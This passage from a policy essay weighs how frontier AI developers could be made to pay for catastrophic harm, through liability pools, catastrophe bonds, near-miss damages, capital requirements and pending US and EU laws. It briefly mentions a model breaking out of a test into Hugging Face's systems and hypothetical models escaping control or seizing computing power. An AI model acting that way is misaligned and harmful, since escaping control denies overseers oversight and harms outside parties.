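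But the developer that causes the disaster loses no more than it would have without the pool, so the pool can improve its behavior only through pressure from its rivals. Those rivals can't see its unreleased models or logs unless it agrees. Friedman's example inputs for setting each developer's share also mostly measure size, so a developer could reduce its share more easily by shrinking than by taking more care. And a disaster that ruined one developer would probably reduce the value of the others just when they had to pay.

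Friedman also considers whether developers might take more risk if they expected rivals to pay. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before the others owe anything. A capital requirement would make that first payment larger. But Friedman worries that spending everything could destroy a company whose safety work the world needed, and suggests that the pool could lend it money instead.

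American nuclear operators already share liability under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, payable at no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With about 95 reactors, these payments add up to roughly $15 billion, though collecting it all could take more than six years. The law caps the industry's liability at the insurance and these payments combined, and leaves Congress to decide on further compensation.

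These later payments cost operators nothing until an accident happens, and the maximum is the same for a safe reactor as for a dangerous one. The scheme therefore provides money for victims but puts no yearly price on risk. There are also fewer AI developers than reactors. CSIS notes that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses.

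### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money from investors before a disaster. A separate company holds the money in safe assets, and the business that wants protection makes a high yearly payment to the investors. If a disaster that meets the bond's terms occurs, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of it. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

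AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for frontier developers. It assumes a 2% expected loss each year and a risk premium of four to six times that amount, so a developer would pay investors 10% to 14% of the bond's value a year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million in total. The proposal suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The likely buyers are hedge funds and specialist funds that already buy catastrophe bonds.

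Those funds buy hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors who owned those shares would lose money on both the shares and the bond, and would want a higher return for holding the bond. Some might hedge by betting against technology stocks when they buy the bond.

The trigger, the event that makes the bond pay out, is hard to define. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of computing power, allows fast payment but may not match the harm. If the trigger had been a model breaking out of a test and into another company's systems, the Hugging Face attack would have cost investors their money even though it did little lasting damage. A third option is to pay when losses across the industry pass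 a set level, but then investors in a careful developer's bond also lose money because of a careless developer. AI Frontiers suggests a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it.

A regulator could learn something from the price of these bonds, but not the full cost of a disaster. A 12% yield could combine a 2% expected loss with a 10% risk premium, or a 4% expected loss with an 8% premium. Differences between developers' yields on otherwise identical bonds would be more informative. The yield also reflects only the chance of reaching the trigger, because investors in a $500 million bond lose the same amount whether the harm is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

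AI Frontiers adds that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors found the trigger vague or expected the developer to hide information.

Developers could find the bonds expensive. A billion dollars of cover would cost $100 million to $140 million a year, while holding a billion dollars of capital would cost $30 million at a carrying cost of 3%. The bonds provide outside money that is ready to pay out, but this weakens them as a deterrent because investors bear the loss instead of the developer's owners. AI Frontiers therefore proposes that each developer's payment rise and fall with an independent index of its safety practices.

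### Charging for near misses

The arrangements described so far pay for a disaster after it happens, and none can pay for the worst ones. Weil proposes punitive damages, on top of compensation for victims, for developers whose conduct nearly caused a catastrophe. A developer would then pay before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money and the courts still worked.

Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident in which a model escapes its controls. In one incident out of 100, the model does $500 billion of harm, and in the others it does very little. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If courts award about $5 billion after each minor incident, the developer also expects to pay about $500 million a year. Each award is a hundredth of what the catastrophe would cost, and a capital requirement could help by ensuring that the developer had the money to pay it.

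Courts would have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster. If one in 10,000 incidents became a catastrophe instead of one in 100, the right award would be only about $50 million. A court would at least have evidence about a real incident, whereas a regulator setting a capital charge has to estimate the probability before any incident has happened. But large awards would give developers a strong reason to hide incidents that outsiders had not noticed, so courts or regulators would also have to punish concealment.

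### A $100 billion loss in layers

A government could combine several of these arrangements. CSIS describes a sketch from a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, in which private money pays roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool pays up to the low tens of billions, and the federal government backs both. The example below adds a capital requirement of $20 billion and the $2 billion of insurance that Trout proposes. It assumes a developer with a 1% annual chance of causing a $100 billion accident.

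| Who pays | Share of the loss | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, from its capital | First $0.5bn | $5m |
| The insurer | Next $2bn | $20m |
| The developer, from the rest of its required capital | Next $19.5bn | $195m |
| Other developers, through the pool | Next $30bn | $300m |
| The government | Last $48bn | $480m |

The insurer pays early so that it also loses money in smaller accidents, which gives it more reason to inspect the developer. The developer uses up its required capital before its competitors owe anything. If four competitors split the pool's share equally, each owes $7.5 billion. A small developer might not be able to pay that, so the shares would have to reflect size as well as risk.

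The layers would compensate every victim, but the developer would still pay too little for the risk. It expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and at least $20 million in premiums, while the other $780 million of expected harm falls on its competitors and the government. To correct this, the pool could collect $300 million a year from the developer in advance, and the government could charge it $480 million a year for the last layer. Both fees would have to fall when the developer became safer. If the developer had to raise the $20 billion specially, at a carrying cost of 3%, it would already pay $600 million a year for that capital, so the two fees should total only $180 million.

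If the same accident did $1 trillion of harm, the first four layers would still pay $52 billion, leaving the government to pay the other $948 billion. The government could limit its commitment in advance, as the American terrorism insurance program does by capping total payouts at $100 billion a year, but victims would then bear any losses above the cap.

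## Putting a capital rule into force

As of early December 2026, no country or American state appears to require frontier developers to hold minimum capital or to prove that they could pay for harm. Congress had not passed any AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with safety plans, disclosure and incident reports. A legislature that wanted a capital rule would have to decide whom it covers, when it starts, what counts as capital and what happens to a company that falls short.

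### Which companies the rule covers

A rich group can put its AI business in a subsidiary with little money of its own. Suppose the group has $300 billion of capital and the subsidiary has $1 billion. If only the subsidiary is liable, the owners have just $1 billion at stake. The law would have to require the capital in the subsidiary itself or make the parent guarantee the subsidiary's debts to victims. If the rule measured capital across the whole group, the group would pass easily, but victims could still claim only against the subsidiary. American bank regulators set capital requirements for both the bank and its parent.

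The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, counts affiliates' revenue and spending along with the developer's own. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary, so read literally it could miss a parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly. This looks like a drafting mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for strict liability, exempts passive investors and covers a parent that has day-to-day authority over AI development. A parent might escape by leaving those decisions to the subsidiary's managers, so a capital rule should also cover parents on the basis of ownership.

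Size thresholds can also exempt companies that a capital rule should cover. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty applies to developers with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. A lab that had spent $10 billion without selling anything would be exempt, even though it might have little left to pay victims. Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train large models and have either $500 million of yearly AI revenue or $1 billion of yearly research spending. Those rules would probably cover the lab, so a capital rule should also apply to developers that meet either a revenue or a spending threshold.

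The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts customers and voids contracts that make them reimburse the developer. Customers usually decide what an agent can access, but most couldn't raise enough capital for a catastrophe, and they can't test the model as well as its developer can. If several frontier developers helped build a model, victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. For example, if two developers were equally responsible for $10 billion of harm and one had only $1 billion, the other would have to pay $9 billion. A developer that let a less wealthy one build on its model would therefore need enough capital to cover the damages that company couldn't pay.

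A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may earn nothing from later use, so a charge on usage or revenue would be zero. The model bill would keep the developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. A capital rule could match this by setting an amount at release and requiring the developer to hold it for five years. At a carrying cost of 3% a year, holding $10 billion of capital would cost $1.5 billion in total. Few developers would publish a model on those terms. That seems right for a very dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies. For a model too weak to do much damage, the amount should be close to zero.

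### Before training, internal use or release

A capital charge that began only at release would miss accidents in testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would also reward a developer for keeping its most capable model in-house, where outsiders see the least of it. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use, and verifiers would assess those risks at the very largest developers.

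Before training, a regulator knows little more than how much computing power the developer plans to use, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. But once the model is finished, the developer has spent the money and will press the regulator to let it earn that money back. A small capital requirement before training would at least show that the developer could raise capital.

The capital requirement could then rise in stages. Suppose the regulator requires $2 billion before a large training run, $6 billion before staff use the model and $16.1 billion before customers do. At 3% a year, holding this capital would cost $5 million a month during training, $15 million during internal use and about $40 million after release. A developer that found a problem in testing would therefore save about $25 million for each month it delayed the release. It would usually lose much more than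 that in revenue, so the stages would do little to slow a race between developers.

### What counts as capital

An AI developer's capital can vanish when its assets lose value, and many of those assets would lose value in the same disaster that produced the claims. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that the largest AI, cloud and chip companies own parts of each other, so trouble at one can quickly spread to the rest.

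Suppose a developer has $25 billion of chips and data centers, $10 billion of shares in other AI companies and $5 billion of cash. A disaster leaves it owing victims $20 billion. The disaster also halves the value of the chips and data centers and cuts the value of the shares by 60%, so the developer's total assets fall from $40 billion to $21.5 billion.

The table compares a developer that has only ordinary capital with two that also own $20 billion of government bonds. The bonds are in a segregated account that only victims can claim, and all other claims rank equally. Loans cost 6% a year, the bonds yield 4%, and capital costs three percentage points more than loans.

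| | No bonds | Bonds bought with loans | Bonds bought with new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital before the disaster | $20bn | $20bn | $40bn |
| Loans | $20bn | $40bn | $20bn |
| Victims receive | $10.75bn | $20bn | $20bn |
| Lenders receive | $10.75bn | $21.5bn | $20bn |
| Owners keep | $0 | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Yearly cost of the bonds | $0 | $0.4bn | $1.0bn |

The first developer seemed to have exactly enough capital, but its victims get little more than half of what it owes them. The bonds pay victims in full, whether lenders or shareholders fund them. But if the developer borrows to buy the bonds, its owners have no more at stake than before, and its lenders bear the extra loss. Only buying them with money from new shares both protects the victims and gives the owners more to lose. A regulator could compromise by requiring ordinary capital for most of the amount and segregated bonds for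 the accidents it thinks most likely.

A regulator shouldn't count on a developer's high share price to cover large claims, because a disaster could make the price fall sharply. A developer worth $2 trillion could in theory pay a $100 billion judgment by selling new shares worth 5% of its value. But the Nasdaq index fell by 80% after the dot-com boom, as Ramzanali notes. If a disaster did the same to the developer's share price, the developer might still raise the money, but it would have to sell new shares worth a quarter of its remaining value to investors who didn't know how many more claims were coming.

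Model weights shouldn't count as capital either. Companies usually treat research as an expense, so most of the weights' value is missing from the accounts anyway. After a disaster, a government might ban the model. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would also bind whoever took over the developer's business. If the model was still legal to sell, selling it to pay victims could spread the danger.

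Regulators would also have to watch for circular investment. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the developer's capital rises by $10 billion. But if the chipmaker counts those shares toward its own capital, the same $10 billion counts as capital at two companies that could fail together. International rules already require banks to deduct from their capital any shares they hold in each other to inflate it.

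### What happens when a developer falls short

American banks face stricter limits as their capital falls. A bank's highest-quality capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of at least 2.5 percentage points. The bank can use the buffer in a bad year, but the rules then limit its dividends, share buybacks and executive bonuses, at first to 60% of recent profits and eventually to nothing. If its capital falls below the minimum, a 1991 law requires regulators to take "prompt corrective action."

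| Bank's capital | What happens to the bank | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7% of risk-weighted assets | Limits on dividends, buybacks and bonuses | The same limits, and no increase in the use of its riskiest products |
| Below 4.5% | A plan to restore capital, and limits on growth | No new releases or larger training runs |
| Below 3% | Regulators can make it sell shares, replace managers or accept a buyer | The same powers, and withdrawal of its riskiest products |
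| Tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | Regulators normally close it within 90 days | A receiver takes control of the company and its model weights |

If a developer's minimum were $20 billion, the first limits would begin at $31 billion and the third step at $13 billion, using the same proportions. Limits on dividends would hardly affect a developer that reinvests everything, so limits on growth should begin earlier than they do for banks. These growth limits should apply to usage and computing power instead of assets, and should begin while the owners still have enough to lose that they won't gamble.

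Closing an AI developer would be harder than closing a bank. Regulators can often move a failed bank's deposits to another bank over a weekend, but thousands of businesses might depend on a failed developer's models. A receiver would have to keep the safe models running, guard the weights and keep enough safety staff to do both.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would provide some of the powers needed to enforce a capital rule. An order could stop a model's development, internal use or release, and would normally extend to modified versions and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the Commerce Department could issue one only for an imminent catastrophic risk, not for a lack of capital, and would have to renew it every 90 days. The bill would also bar federal agencies from restricting a model because of such a risk in any other way unless another law expressly allowed it.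 A federal capital law would need to expressly allow its own restrictions on models, or developers could challenge them in court.

### New entrants and companies abroad

Any capital requirement favors companies that already have money. The best response to this problem is to base the amount on how much harm the product could cause. A start-up whose agent can lose at most $100 million, because ordinary software enforces its spending limits, would need $100 million of capital. A start-up training a model as dangerous as those of the leading developers would need as much capital as they do, because its accidents would be just as harmful. The rule would still protect the largest developers from competition, which is a real drawback. Insurance could reduce it only if insurers offered enough cover.

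Developers might also move abroad. A legislature could respond by applying the rule to models that people in the country use, wherever the developer is. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this for liability by covering any frontier model that people can access from the state. Bank regulation offers a precedent for capital. The United States requires the largest foreign banks to put most of their American subsidiaries under a local holding company with its own capital.

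At a carrying cost of 3%, a $16.1 billion requirement would cost $484 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter. A developer of that size wouldn't leave the American market to avoid it, but a smaller one might. No rule about market access would stop people from downloading a foreign model. A country would need international agreements to cover those models, or would have to accept some use of models outside the rule.

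### Tightening after an accident

After a serious accident, a regulator would want to raise the charge for every developer just when investors were least willing to buy their shares. Ramzanali expects that if investors lose confidence in AI, they will reduce financing or demand lower valuations, and companies will respond by cutting staff and research. Those cuts could include safety work.

Bank regulators can lower part of the requirement in a crisis so that banks keep lending. Spanish banks that entered the 2008 crisis with larger buffers cut lending less. But an AI accident may show that the products are more dangerous than anyone thought, in which case lowering the charge would be a mistake. The regulator could instead let a developer use its buffer to pay victims. It could raise the charge gradually for products already on the market and immediately for new releases. Raising it immediately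 for new releases would also keep a struggling start-up from rushing out a risky model before the charge rose.

A developer that couldn't raise the required capital would have to sell less of its riskier products. That does less damage than a cut in bank lending, at least when customers can switch to safer ones.

### Pressure to lower the requirement

Requirements can also become too loose when no accident has happened for years. In 2023, American regulators proposed a large increase in capital requirements for banks, which failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors. On March 19, 2026, regulators proposed lower requirements, and only one governor voted against the proposals. According to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), the highest-quality capital that banks must hold would fall by about 2.4% at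 the largest banks, 3.0% at mid-sized ones and 7.8% at most smaller ones.

Supporters of the change argue, in Mayer Brown's summary, that requirements would match risks more closely and distort lending less. Banks could offer more mortgages and plan around a settled rule. The French evidence gives this some support, since banks there lent less when their requirements rose.

The case against the changes is strongest for the largest banks. For every $100 billion of capital these banks must have now, the changes to the general rules would add $1.4 billion, while the changes to the surcharge would remove $3.8 billion. The surcharge is the part of the requirement meant to reflect harm to outsiders, and the Federal Reserve suspected in its 2015 white paper that it was already too low. Admati and other critics of thin bank capital argue that low requirements mostly benefit banks' owners at taxpayers'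 expense. The Spanish evidence also suggests that banks should build up their buffers in good years.

AI companies would have the money to press for similar cuts. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Small details of a law can also make it easier to loosen than to tighten. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, officials could raise the size thresholds to exempt developers but could not lower them to cover more.

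A capital law could set a minimum that rises with inflation, let the regulator increase it, and leave any reduction to the legislature. A determined legislature could still lower the minimum, and one set too high would be harder to correct.

### What pending bills would do to liability

Owners risk losing their capital only if courts can make the company pay damages, and the FRONTIER Act would leave liability largely to existing law. It would create no new liability for developers and would override state laws on AI developers only on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state could probably still impose a capital requirement, but it might not be able to demand the audits and incident reports it needed to set the amount.

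Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they caused death or serious injury through willful misconduct. Victims would have one fewer company to claim against, and a careless verifier would have less to lose. In September, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

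Anthropic's draft bill would also leave most claims for damages alone. Anthony Cimino, who heads the company's federal affairs team, says the bill preserves state common law on liability, and Anthropic's earlier framework rejects any immunity for developers that comply with federal rules. The draft is more restrictive about stopping a dangerous model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop one, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

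Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That ban could stop a state from halting releases by a developer short of capital. Cimino has promised to revise the language on state law.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would increase liability the most, because it applies strict liability to catastrophes. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence. The bill would also override contract terms that limit liability or force victims into arbitration. But it doesn't require developers to hold capital or insurance, so a developer could owe far more than it had.

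**Illinois SB 3444** would do nearly the reverse. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would owe nothing for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). These harms include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage, but nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. OpenAI supported the bill in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic backed a rival bill that would make developers liable for certain harms to children.

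The table shows the effect on a capital charge for the earlier product, which has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of doing $500 billion. It lists how much capital makes the owners pay the full expected harm at a carrying cost of 3%, and how much they save each year by halving the chance of the smaller accident if the requirement doesn't change.

| Liability for both accidents | Required capital | Owners' yearly saving |
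|---|---|---|
| Strict, as in the Future of Life Institute's bill | $16.1bn | $50m |
| Victims win half the time | $18.0bn | $25m |
| None, as in SB 3444 if the developer wasn't reckless | $20.0bn | $0 |

The regulator could make up for the lost liability by requiring only $3.9 billion more capital. But the owners would no longer save anything by preventing the smaller accident unless the regulator noticed the improvement and lowered the charge. A law like SB 3444 would make the whole incentive depend on the regulator's estimates.

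The **European Union** is making it easier to sue AI developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, so developers are strictly liable for defects. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its link to the harm when a case is too technical for the victim to prove. The directive also stops countries from capping a company's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect, which the old rules allowed at €70 million or more.

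Victims must still show that the product was defective, or give the court grounds to presume it. In most cases a developer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This may often be possible with a new kind of model. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other laws. The directive also doesn't require developers to have capital or insurance, so removing the cap helps victims of a very large accident only if the developer can pay.
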